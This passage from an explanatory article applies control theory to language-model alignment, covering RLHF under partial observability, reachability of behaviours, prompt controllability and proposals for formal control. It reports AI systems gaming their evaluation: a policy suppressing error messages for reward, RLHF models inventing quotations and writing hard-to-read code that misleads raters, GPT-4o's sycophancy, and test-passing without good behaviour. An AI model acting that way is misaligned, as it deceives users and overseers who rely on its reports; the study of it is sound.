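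The CUDA example fails this condition. A successful installation produces the same message whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the rater considers the two cases equally likely, the comparisons determine only the average of their rewards. The true reward is 10 in both cases, but rewards of 30 with suppression and −10 without it also average 10, so they would fit every comparison just as well. A policy trained on those values would always suppress errors.

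In another example, the true reward can still be found. The agent installs Python and then tries to install NumPy, a package for numerical computing. A successful NumPy installation leaves no message. Suppose the rater believes that a silent log means success 90% of the time and that the agent stopped after Python the other 10%, and gives the log an average value of 5.5. If other logs show that stopping after Python is worth 1, a successful installation must be worth $(5.5 - 0.1 \times 1)/0.9 = 6$.

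Lang and colleagues tested the correction with a simulated rater in four settings. Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four, and the corrected version found it in three. They attribute one success to luck, because the comparisons didn't determine the reward. They prove that, if the condition holds, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the reward. Applying the method to real raters is much harder, because beliefs differ from person to person and nobody forms a belief about the entire state of a computer.

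### More persuasive without being more correct

Raters can also miss errors even when they have all the information in front of them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks with known correct answers. For reading comprehension, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For programming, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases.

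Wen and colleagues fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters using PPO. They tried two reward models for the reading task, one trained on ratings of similar arguments and one on general chat preferences. They had too few ratings of programs, so they imitated a hurried rater by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests. They then compared evaluations of 250 questions per task before and after training.

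| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong evaluations | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. With the reward model trained on similar arguments, evaluators did worse than random guessing. The last column counts only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so it measures how convincing the errors were.

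The trained reading model supported wrong answers with invented quotations and consistent arguments, whereas the original model sometimes contradicted itself. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read. In one case its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% of the full set for the original model's program.

Less effort by the evaluators doesn't explain the result, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward, rather than PPO, caused the result.

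The programming result is the least surprising of the three, since the reward was based on only two tests. The reading result with general chat preferences is stronger evidence, because that reward model came from a widely used source and nobody had designed it to be exploitable. The study doesn't show what would happen with more expert evaluators or more time.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect flawed programs automatically with a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. Such probes had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but on the RLHF model the probe did little better than chance.

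### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A related problem affected ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

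The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 1.0 higher than a flattering one, and three new signals each score the flattering reply 0.4 higher. The honest reply still leads by 0.6 if only one new signal is added, but the flattering reply leads by 0.2 if all three are.

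The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a trial liked it. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

The trial was a poor check on the new reward signal because both relied on users' immediate reactions, and adding more users would not have fixed that. But the flattery was visible in the text, and the expert testers noticed that something seemed off, so this was partly a failure to act on the available evidence. OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment and doesn't measure how much each change contributed.

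Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already had a section on avoiding sycophancy. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when metrics are good, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### Costs, rewards and preferences

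*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) argues that human preferences are not one fixed quantity. If so, better measurements of them may not be enough. RLHF took its optimisation methods from control, where a cost is clearly defined, such as the energy a machine uses in one run. Reinforcement learning also assumes that the reward is the same whenever the same action is taken in the same state.

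Preferences change with experience, and may shift while a person labels many examples in a row. They also depend on how the options appear on the screen. Reward-model training still treats all the comparisons as independent evidence about a single fixed function.

Raters also disagree. Suppose that 60% of them prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives short answers a reward that is higher by $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$. If the reference model writes both equally often, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ writes short answers 98% of the time for everyone, including the 40% who prefer long ones.

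Some disagreements between raters can't be captured by giving each answer a single score. If one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best-fitting scores are equal, as if nobody had a preference. Lambert and colleagues also cite theorems from social choice theory showing that no method of combining preferences can meet every fairness criterion. A theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern justifies representing preferences as numbers, but only for one person whose preferences are consistent.

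The contrast with control is partly one of degree. Engineers often choose a cost function for convenience, such as squared temperature error as a proxy for comfort. But an engineer can run the heating, ask the occupants if they are comfortable and change the weights in the cost function, while a chatbot's developer has to satisfy millions of people with different requests.

Lambert and colleagues offer a conceptual argument and don't measure how much drift or conflict harms a trained model. InstructGPT's raters agreed on most comparisons, so there were many shared preferences to learn from. Lambert and colleagues make three modest proposals for developers: to evaluate reward models separately, to consider ratings of several qualities instead of one overall choice, and to document whose preferences a model reflects.

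### Giving raters better information

Several methods add a new kind of measurement, much as a kilometre marker does for the car's passenger.

| Method | What becomes visible | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting a task into parts | Errors in pieces short enough to check | Errors in how the pieces fit together |
| Critique models, which list faults in an answer | Specific errors that a rater can verify | Faults that the critique omits |
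| Debate between two models | The case against an answer | Errors that neither side finds or can explain |
| Generated test cases | A program's behaviour on inputs that the rater wouldn't have tried | Its behaviour on all other inputs |
| Checks on later outcomes | Effects that appear only after the rating | Effects that nobody traces back to the answer |
| Verifiable rewards | Whether the final result passes an automatic check | Everything outside the check, such as unsound reasoning |

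The first four methods help people while they rate. Wen and colleagues note that most studies of such assistance hadn't tested it on subtle, misleading errors, although an early study of critiques had. These errors matter most because RLHF tends to remove the obvious ones. If raters accept 65% of wrong answers and a critique model exposes a random half of the errors, raters then accept only about 33%. If the critique model always misses one type of error, further training can lead the policy to make more errors of that type.

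Checking outcomes later can reveal what a rater could not see at first, just as measuring a car's position twice reveals its speed. A program that looks correct may crash a week later, and a flattered user may come to regret a decision. OpenAI's plan to give weight to long-term satisfaction is a step toward such checks, but satisfaction after several months depends on many other things, and people can remain satisfied with bad advice.

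Verifiable rewards don't depend on a rater's impression, but no complete check exists for tact or good advice. Wen and colleagues' models improved when correctness itself was the reward. However, the reward that made their programs misleading was also an automatic check, and it used two tests, while the full set had 34 on average. Gaps in automatic checks still matter for current models, because METR's 2026 result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on whether cheating counted as success.

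Lang and colleagues mention two further options. Developers could combine many cheap ratings based on partial information with a few expensive ones based on the full record. Raters could also question the model about what it did, but this requires finding out what the model's internal state represents and translating it into terms people understand, a problem that was unsolved when they wrote. Without a solution, the model's replies are more text for raters to judge, and training can reward a reassuring reply even if it is false.

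## Which behaviours fine-tuning can reach

Even raters who had complete information and rewarded every answer correctly could rate only the answers that the model writes. If it never writes a good one, they have nothing to reward. The corresponding question in control engineering is reachability, or whether a system's inputs can bring it to a given state.

### Reachability and the rank test

A state is reachable if some permitted sequence of inputs takes the system there from its starting state. A system is controllable if every state is reachable from every other state. Suppose a linear system has $n$ state variables and its next state is $x' = Ax + Bu$. It is controllable if and only if the matrices $B, AB, \ldots, A^{n-1}B$, written side by side, have $n$ linearly independent columns. $B$ describes how the latest input affects the current state, and $AB$ describes how the input before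 it does. Kalman introduced controllability together with observability, whose test for linear systems mirrors this one.

Suppose there are two rooms with a heater only in room 1. Without outside influences, each room keeps its temperature. Either the wall between the rooms is perfectly insulated, or a gap in it adds 1% of room 1's temperature error to room 2 every period. (For simplicity, room 1 loses nothing.) The columns $B$ and $AB$ are then

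$$\text{insulated: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \text{ rank } 1 \qquad\qquad \text{gap: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}, \text{ rank } 2$$

With the insulated wall, no input can change the temperature of room 2. With the gap, every combination of temperatures is reachable, but the rank test doesn't measure how much heating or cooling this takes. To make room 2 one degree warmer within two periods and leave room 1 on target, the controller must heat room 1 by 100 degrees and then cool it by 100. No ordinary heater could do that, so reachability in practice also depends on how large the inputs can be and how much time is available.

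### The minimum KL cost of a behaviour

In fine-tuning, the target is a policy that shows some behaviour often enough, and the limit on KL divergence plays the role of the heater's power. Let $p$ be the probability of the behaviour under the reference model and $q$ its probability after training. The cheapest change multiplies the probability of every answer that shows the behaviour by $q/p$ and that of every other answer by $(1-q)/(1-p)$. Any other way of reaching $q$ also changes the proportions within one of the two groups, which adds to the divergence. Therefore

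$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\ge\; q \ln \frac{q}{p} + (1-q) \ln \frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

If $p$ is zero, the penalty is infinite for any positive $q$. The closed-form optimum only multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so a behaviour with zero probability stays at zero. Exact zeros are rare, since a language model's output layer gives every token a positive probability. They occur mainly when sampling excludes the least likely tokens.

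For small positive probabilities, the cost is surprisingly low:

| Probability under the reference model | Minimum KL to reach 50% | Average number of answers until the first example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.6 nats | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.9 nats | 10,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 9.7 nats | 1 billion |

Ziegler and colleagues let their story model reach a KL divergence of 10 nats from its reference model. That would have been enough to raise the frequency of a behaviour from one in a billion answers to half of all answers.

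The gain in reward must also outweigh the KL penalty for changing the policy. Under the optimal policy, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies a behaviour's odds by $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$, this raises a probability of 1 in 10,000 to 69%, but a probability of 1 in a billion to only 0.002%. At InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, the same advantage would make even the rarer behaviour almost certain.

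### Why sampling is usually the tighter limit

InstructGPT's reinforcement learning sampled 256,000 answers. A behaviour with a probability of one in a billion would have had a 0.03% chance of appearing at least once. The policy gradient is an average over sampled answers, so a behaviour that never appears in the sample is never rewarded, even if the objective overwhelmingly favours it. The last column of the table grows in proportion to $1/p$, while the KL penalty grows only with $\log(1/p)$.

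The problem is worse for a single difficult question. If the model solves it once in 10,000 attempts and writes eight answers each time the question comes up, the chance that at least one is correct is about 0.08%. GRPO gets no reward signal from a group in which every answer is wrong. AlphaZero avoided this problem because it played against itself, and one side usually won however badly both played.

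The sampling limit can be less strict for a neural network because all its behaviours share the same weights. Rewards for easier problems may raise the success rate on a harder one from one in a billion to one in 10,000, and sampling can then find a solution. But rewards can't remove the network's own limits. For example, a model that may write only 8,000 tokens can't complete a derivation that takes it 12,000.

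| Source of the limit | What it restricts | What relaxes it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | How far a given reward can raise a behaviour's probability | A lower $\beta$ or a larger difference in reward |
| Sampling | Which behaviours ever earn a reward | More samples, easier problems first, or examples to imitate |
| Network | What the model can compute, and which behaviours its weights can combine | A larger model or a longer token limit |

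### The dispute over new abilities

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

For mathematics, they compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained using GRPO, with correctness as the only reward. The trained versions did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In a separate training run, the success rate on single attempts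 at the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

A model can reach a correct number through faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They found the same pattern in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible.

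The choice of algorithm hardly mattered. Six methods, including PPO, GRPO and RLOO, all left a gap of more than 40 points between the trained model's single-attempt score and the base model's pass@256. Sampling the trained model more randomly didn't restore its coverage. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 barely changed pass@1 but greatly lowered pass@128. A penalty this weak allows almost any concentration of probability, which explains why it didn't improve pass@128, but the drop remains unexplained.

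In contrast, a model trained by distillation to imitate solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 stayed well above its base model across the range of $k$. This fits the sampling limit, because a teacher supplies solutions that the student would rarely or never write on its own.

The strongest claim by Yue and colleagues, that the base model already contains all the trained model's reasoning paths, has weaker support. It relies partly on an analysis, covering only two problems, of how likely the base model was to write the trained model's answers. The claim also needs a limit on $k$, the number of attempts. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the set of problems that it can solve at least once with unlimited attempts. But a model that gives every token a positive probability would eventually produce any solution that fits its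 length limit, so under this definition training could add almost nothing. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and defend their test by arguing that base models succeeded within a practical number of attempts, 128 to 1,024.

### Longer training and the evidence of 2026

One reply was that the training runs had been too short. ProRL, a 2025 project, reported that prolonged training does expand the set of problems a model can solve. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, examined its successor ProRL v2 and 19 other released models, comparing each with the model it had started from. Each model wrote eight answers per problem, and Yang divided the gain in single-attempt accuracy into three parts:

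- **Finishing** is the gain from reaching an answer before the token limit.
- **Reliability** is the gain from being right more often among finished answers.
- **Reach** is the gain on problems for which the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the same quantity with the models' roles reversed.

Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four physics and mathematics sets. At the token limit used in its training, ProRL v2's entire gain in physics came from finishing more of its answers. Across the 20 models, the number of training steps was almost uncorrelated with a stricter version of reach. Many apparent discoveries were also due to chance. Yang checked 121 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem, and the starting model solved 87 of them when given 56 more attempts at each.

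The starting models in Yang's study had already learned long reasoning, mostly from stronger teachers, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add. The definition of reach is also strict, because it excludes problems that the starting model never solved but where it ran out of tokens on some attempts. Counting those problems as unsolved raises ProRL v2's reach to 6.7 points.

*KARL* (2026) found larger effects. It trained agents and measured the best score among $k$ attempts. The score rose across the whole range of $k$, and the agents solved some prompts that they had never solved before. Yang's repeated sampling gives reason for caution about the newly solved prompts, but the rise across the whole range is harder to attribute to chance. The original model might still catch up with many more attempts.

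*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changed the training objective, and in most of its tests the trained model's pass@k exceeded the base model's even at large $k$. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the model trained with the new method solved three problems that neither the base model nor a GRPO-trained version solved. Both of those models also assigned low probability to its solutions. Three problems is a small sample, but the result suggests that the narrowing Yue and colleagues observed is partly due to the usual objective.

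Differences between starting models seem to explain much of the remaining disagreement. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school mathematics problems. When supervised fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning only sharpened the existing distribution. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that the answer to the general question depends on whether the starting model has the individual skills that a task needs and whether it ever combines them into a complete solution. In its experiments on synthetic tasks, reinforcement learning improved only models that already produced some complete solutions. Training on examples of how to combine skills led models to produce such solutions, and reinforcement learning then brought large gains.

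A calculation shows why this order works. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It solves the problem about once in 1,000 attempts, and 0.8% of groups of eight answers contain a success. If examples raise the success rate per step to 80%, the model solves the problem 11% of the time, and 60% of groups contain a success.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that reinforcement learning needs at least occasional successes to work with, but not the broader claim that it can never add abilities. In a small training run on physics problems, Yang found that reward raised the success rate on a problem only after the model had solved it at least once. Whether going from one success in 10,000 attempts to one in two counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition, but a user who asks once goes from almost certain failure to an even chance of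 success.

### Prompts as control inputs

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, but users can still influence the model through their prompts. The survey *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) treats prompts, changes to the weights and changes to internal activations as different kinds of control input. If the weights are fixed and no prompt can produce an output, the limit lies in the network.

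*Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) is one of the first formal treatments of controllability in language models. It defines the state as the text in the model's context window, and the reachable set as the complete sentences the model can generate from a given start. It calls a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some input makes the model almost certain to produce it within a limited number of steps. "Meaningful" here covers anything that could be assembled from pieces of text on the internet, including nonsense somebody might have posted.

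They prove two conditions for control over the last few tokens. The necessary condition is that every possible output has at least one context that produces it. Suppose a toy model has three tokens and answers A with B, B with B, and C with A. It never produces C, so no user can make it do so. The sufficient condition is much stricter and requires that, with the rest of the context fixed, each possible output comes from exactly one choice of one particular token.

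These theorems don't establish that real models are controllable. To argue that they are, Soatto and colleagues postulate that a well-trained model maps meanings to meanings almost one to one, and call this assumption "the most fragile element of our analysis". Testing it directly would require an impossibly large search, and their experiments tested other assumptions.

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) use a measurable definition of controllability. They place a control input of at most $k$ tokens before a given text and let the model continue with its most probable token. A target is reachable if at least one such input makes the model produce it. A model is $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable on a dataset if at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the targets is unreachable.

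Their theorem concerns self-attention, the part of the network in which tokens exchange information. The output of a self-attention layer is the sum of a contribution from the control tokens and a contribution from the given text. To reach a target, the control tokens must cancel whatever part of the text's contribution points away from it. Let $Y_\perp$ be that part when the layer processes the text alone. The target is unreachable if, at any position in the text,

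$$\|Y_\perp\| > k\,\gamma$$

where $\gamma$ depends on the given text, the layer's weights and the maximum size of the vectors that represent the tokens. If the left side is 12 and $\gamma$ is 2, five control tokens can't be enough. With six, the theorem leaves the question open. It also covers only one layer, whereas a language model has many, with other operations between them.

In experiments on three models with 7 to 40 billion parameters, Bhargava and colleagues used passages from Wikipedia and up to ten control tokens:

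| Target token | Share reachable |
|---|---|
| The word that actually came next | At least 97% |
| One of the 75 tokens the model considered most likely | At least 85% |
| Any token, from the most to the least likely (Falcon-7b) | 46% |

These are lower bounds, because a search can miss inputs that work. Among the reachable tokens in the last row, the number of control tokens needed hardly depended on how likely the target initially was. Four or fewer control tokens were enough to make some of the least likely tokens the most likely. But each target was a single token, so these results don't imply that a long answer can be controlled.

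In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) measured how well ordinary requests control properties of whole texts. They asked three small models for stories at different levels of formality and, after each attempt, told the model whether the story was too formal or too informal. Within five turns, none of the models could cover the full range from at least 90% of the starting conversations. Two of them could when the first request included five examples. Larger models did better, but even one with 14 billion parameters missed the requested level by about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.33 for random levels. The models also often overshot after a correction.

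These results are compatible with the high rates that Bhargava and colleagues found. Their study searched over arbitrary token sequences for any input that worked, while these results come from ordinary requests that a typical user might make. A model can therefore have a very large reachable set and still be hard for its users to control.

### Low probability and unreachability

Fine-tuning often aims to suppress a behaviour, and the same three limits apply in reverse. Removing a behaviour that occurs in 1% of answers can take as little as 0.01 nats of KL divergence, but a finite penalty never removes it completely. If the behaviour loses 1 point of reward and $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimal policy still shows it about once in two million answers. At that rate, a run of InstructGPT's size would have only about a 12% chance of sampling it even once, so there would rarely be an example to penalise.

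A behaviour's average probability also does not show how much that probability varies between contexts. A behaviour with an average probability of one in a million might have that probability in every context, or it might be certain in one context in a million and never occur in the others. A few tokens can turn a very unlikely output into the most likely one, so an output's low probability in one context is poor evidence of its probability in others.

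Testing has a similar weakness. Cheng and colleagues calculate how many samples an evaluator needs to be confident of having seen every type of output with at least a chosen probability. With ten types and a chosen probability of 1%, 528 samples give 95% confidence. For a probability of one in a million, the number rises to 5.3 million. The guarantee applies only to the distribution of inputs that the evaluator chose, and a user may choose different inputs.

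Developers therefore can't assume a behaviour is unreachable just because training has made it rare. Soatto and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their theory and recommend safeguards outside the language model, at both its input and output.

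## Proposals to apply formal control theory to alignment

Engineers who design a flight controller can prove before the first flight that it will keep the aircraft stable, provided the errors in their model of the aircraft stay within stated limits. AI developers have no comparable proof for language models and rely mostly on tests. Some researchers therefore want to apply formal control theory to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

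Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that optimal control should be central to alignment research. He objects that much of this research consists of observations about particular models, which are hard to generalise or compare. Red teaming, for example, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, shows how a model responds to the inputs tried but proves nothing about others. Perrier doesn't expect certainty from control theory either. Because language models are random, he prefers stochastic control, whose guarantees concern expected costs or high probabilities, to logical proofs under fixed assumptions.

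### Perrier's example

Perrier illustrates his proposal with a toy model of training. The state is the vector $w$ of the model's weights, and each update subtracts a control $u$ from it:

$$w' = w - u + \xi, \qquad y = c^\top w + v$$

The noise $\xi$ comes from training on small random batches of data. The number $y$ is a score for the model's behaviour, such as its toxicity. The vector $c$, which Perrier assumes is known, gives each weight's contribution to the score, and $v$ is measurement noise. The cost's three terms penalise the score's distance from its target, the size of the weights and the size of the updates.

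This is an LQG problem, so Perrier uses the standard solution. A Kalman filter estimates the weights from the score, and a controller applies the LQR gain to the estimate. He concludes that the combination has "provable minimal expected cost" even though the controller observes only the score.

Perrier doesn't check whether the filter's equation has a solution. A short calculation, which is not in his paper, shows that it usually has none. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of $\xi$, which describes how strongly the noise acts in each direction. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of $v$, and $P$ the covariance matrix of the filter's errors. Perrier's steady-state equation is

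$$P = P - \frac{P c\, c^\top P}{c^\top P c + \sigma^2} + \Sigma$$

The two single $P$ terms cancel, which leaves

$$\Sigma = \frac{(Pc)(Pc)^\top}{c^\top P c + \sigma^2}$$

The numerator on the right is one column multiplied by its own transpose, so it can only represent noise that acts in a single direction. If the noise acts in two or more directions, no matrix $P$ solves the equation.

For example, suppose that a model has two weights, which both start at zero, and that the score measures only the first. Each weight receives independent noise with variance 1, and so does the score. The filter knows both starting values exactly. Its errors then develop as follows:

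| Updates | Error variance, first weight | Error variance, second weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.60 | 3 |
| 100 | 1.62 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1.62 | 10,000 |

The numbers for the first weight match those from value iteration on the scalar regulator, because the two problems share a Riccati equation. The second weight drifts at random, and the score contains no information about it, so the filter's estimate stays at zero and the controller never corrects the weight. If the cost includes the square of this weight, the expected penalty rises by 1 with every update, without limit. A controller that could observe the weight would keep the average cost for it, including control effort, at 1.62 per update.

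Part of Perrier's claim still holds. Over a fixed number of updates, no controller that observes only the score can outperform LQG with suitable time-varying gains. But the lowest possible LQG cost per update keeps growing, so even an optimal controller can perform poorly.

The scored direction also remains controllable, because $c^\top w$ is a one-variable system that the controller measures directly. A developer could therefore hold the toxicity score near its target while the model drifted in every other respect. For a model with a billion weights, the observability matrix has rank 1, and each additional independent score raises the rank by at most 1.

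Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all weights slightly at every update, would restore a steady state. If each weight shrank by 1% per update, the error variance of the second weight would level off at about 50, although the controller still couldn't determine the weight's value.

The example also treats the wrong part of the problem as uncertain. Developers can read every weight exactly during training, but they don't know how the weights determine behaviour. The toy model leaves out this uncertainty by treating $c$ as known and constant. An earlier step in Perrier's example penalises the distance from a set of target weights, but anyone who knew those weights could load them into the model without training it.

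### Models that keep learning

Feedback matters more for a model that keeps learning after release or helps train its successors, because alignment training sets only the starting point and later updates can move the model away from it.

Suppose that each round of learning multiplies a model's deviation from its intended behaviour by 1.1. A deviation of 0.001 grows to 13.8 after 100 rounds, and reducing the initial deviation a hundredfold delays this growth by only 48 rounds. If developers instead measure the deviation after every round and subtract 30% of that value during the next, the deviation shrinks by 20% per round. Even if every round adds a new error of 0.1, the deviation settles at no more than 0.5.

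The good starting point is still necessary. Simple linear controllers work best close to the target, where the system's response is nearly linear, and a model that already behaves well is less likely to work against its correction. The argument also depends on four further conditions:

- **Measurement.** Developers need tests that cover the different ways in which the model can go wrong. Access to every weight and activation helps only if they can interpret what they see.
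- **Intervention.** They need ways to push the model in a known direction, such as further fine-tuning. They don't have to know the exact effect, but the sign must be right. In the example, a correction with the wrong sign would make the deviation grow by 40% per round.
- **A target.** Somebody has to define the intended behaviour precisely enough to calculate the deviation from it.
- **Speed.** If the 30% correction in the example used measurements that were five rounds old, the deviation would oscillate and grow. Developers can avoid this by pausing the model between rounds, which isn't possible with an aircraft in flight.

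Nobody has shown that these conditions hold for a language model. The factor of 1.1 is invented, and no one knows how values would change in a system that improves itself. A model might also learn to pass the tests without behaving well outside them, as the models that misled their human evaluators did. The measured deviation would then fall while the actual deviation grew.

### Feedback control of activations

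Researchers have tested one possible intervention, activation steering, on real language models. It adds a vector to the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as they process a text, and so changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, treats the layers as time steps and calculates the vector with a PID controller.

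They start with two sets of prompts, one associated with the desired behaviour and one with the undesired behaviour. The error at layer $k$ is the difference between the average activations for the two sets:

$$r(k) = \mu_{\text{desired}}(k) - \mu_{\text{undesired}}(k)$$

The steering vector combines the current error, the sum of the errors at earlier layers and the latest change:

$$u(k) = K_p\, r(k) + K_i \sum_{j<k} r(j) + K_d\,\big(r(k) - r(k-1)\big)$$

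In the version for reducing toxicity, the program adds the correction $u(k)$ to the activations for the undesired set, runs the next layer and calculates the new error. Each correction therefore accounts for the effect of the earlier ones.

Several existing steering methods use only the first term, so they are proportional controllers. Nguyen and colleagues point out that such controllers leave a permanent error if the layers keep adding a disturbance. Suppose each layer multiplies the remaining error by 0.9 and adds 0.1. With $K_p = 0.5$, the error settles at 0.18. The integral term keeps growing until it cancels the disturbance, but it can overshoot, and the derivative term reduces the overshoot.

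The feedback in this method runs from layer to layer on the two prompt sets. Developers calculate the vectors once and add the same ones for every user, so the loop doesn't measure whether a particular answer is toxic.

To test the method, Nguyen and colleagues gave two models 1,000 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. A trained classifier and two language models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and QVQ-72B, rated the toxicity of the answers. The table compares PID steering with Mean-AcT, a proportional method that also works layer by layer. Mean-AcT was the best earlier method on all three toxicity measures. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

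| Model and steering | Toxic (classifier) | Toxic (Llama judge) | Toxic (QVQ judge) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, none | 4.17% | 13.42% | 14.17% | 53.1% |
| Gemma2-2B, Mean-AcT | 0.68% | 3.23% | 3.70% | 51.8% |
| Gemma2-2B, PID | 0.51% | 2.90% | 3.40% | 51.3% |
| Llama3-8B, none | 5.80% | 15.00% | 15.81% | 65.3% |
| Llama3-8B, Mean-AcT | 1.21% | 5.09% | 5.73% | 64.2% |
| Llama3-8B, PID | 0.72% | 4.36% | 4.90% | 64.5% |

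PID steering gave the lowest toxicity on every measure, but Mean-AcT achieved most of the same reduction. The two methods' reported ranges overlap for the classifier and the Llama judge, so they differ clearly only in the QVQ judge's scores. Steering also made both models slightly worse at predicting sentences from Wikipedia and lowered their MMLU scores by about one to two points.

In a separate test on the Gemma model, toxicity fell sharply as the integral gain $K_i$ rose from 0 to 0.05 and then levelled off. A small derivative term prevented the instability that a large integral gain could cause.

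### A gap in the stability proof

Nguyen and colleagues also claim a theoretical guarantee. They want to show that the loop is input-to-state stable, which means that the effect of the initial error dies out and bounded disturbances cause only bounded errors. To do this, they approximate the layers by

$$e(k+1) = A(k)\,\big(e(k) - u(k)\big) + w(k)$$

Here $e$ is the average error, $A(k)$ describes how layer $k$ responds to small changes in its input, and $w(k)$ is a disturbance caused by differences between prompts. Let $M$ be an upper limit on the size of $A(k)$, and let $q = M|1-K_p|$. They find that the loop is stable under a controller with proportional and integral terms if $q + MK_i < 1$.

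The published proof contains an algebra error. Nguyen and colleagues bound the error and its running sum with the matrix

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} q & MK_i \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and need both of its growth factors, the eigenvalues, to be smaller than 1. These are the solutions of

$$\lambda^2 - (q+1)\lambda + q - MK_i = 0$$

but the paper has $+MK_i$ at the end. With the correct sign, the left side equals $-MK_i$ at $\lambda = 1$ and is positive for large $\lambda$, so one solution always lies above 1. The bound therefore grows from layer to layer and proves nothing about stability.

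Even without this proof, the stated condition ensures stability in the simplest case, where there is only one activation and $A$ is a positive constant. But it does not ensure stability for $A = -0.5$, $K_p = 1$ and $K_i = 0.1$. These values satisfy the condition, since $0 + 0.05 < 1$, yet the error eventually grows by about 4.8% per layer because the integral term pushes in the wrong direction.

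Nguyen and colleagues report that the layers' response along the initial error is positive in practice, so real models may avoid this case. But the theorem doesn't assume this, and a positive response in one direction doesn't determine what happens in the others. Their theorem for the full PID controller starts from the same condition, so it has the same gap.

The linear approximation raises a further problem because the paper counts the nonlinear effects it leaves out as part of the bounded disturbance. The size of these effects depends on the error and the control, which the theorem is supposed to bound, so the reasoning is partly circular. Even a repaired proof would bound only the average difference between two sets of activations, not how often the model writes toxic text. The evidence on toxicity comes from the experiment.

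### Objections and replies

Perrier discusses several objections to his proposal: language models have billions of parameters, are highly nonlinear, and show behaviours that nobody predicted from their parts. He replies that stochastic and robust control are designed for uncertain systems, and that approximate models can still provide useful bounds. Practical controllers also rarely compute an exact optimum. Model predictive control, for example, plans only a limited number of steps ahead and often uses an approximate solution.

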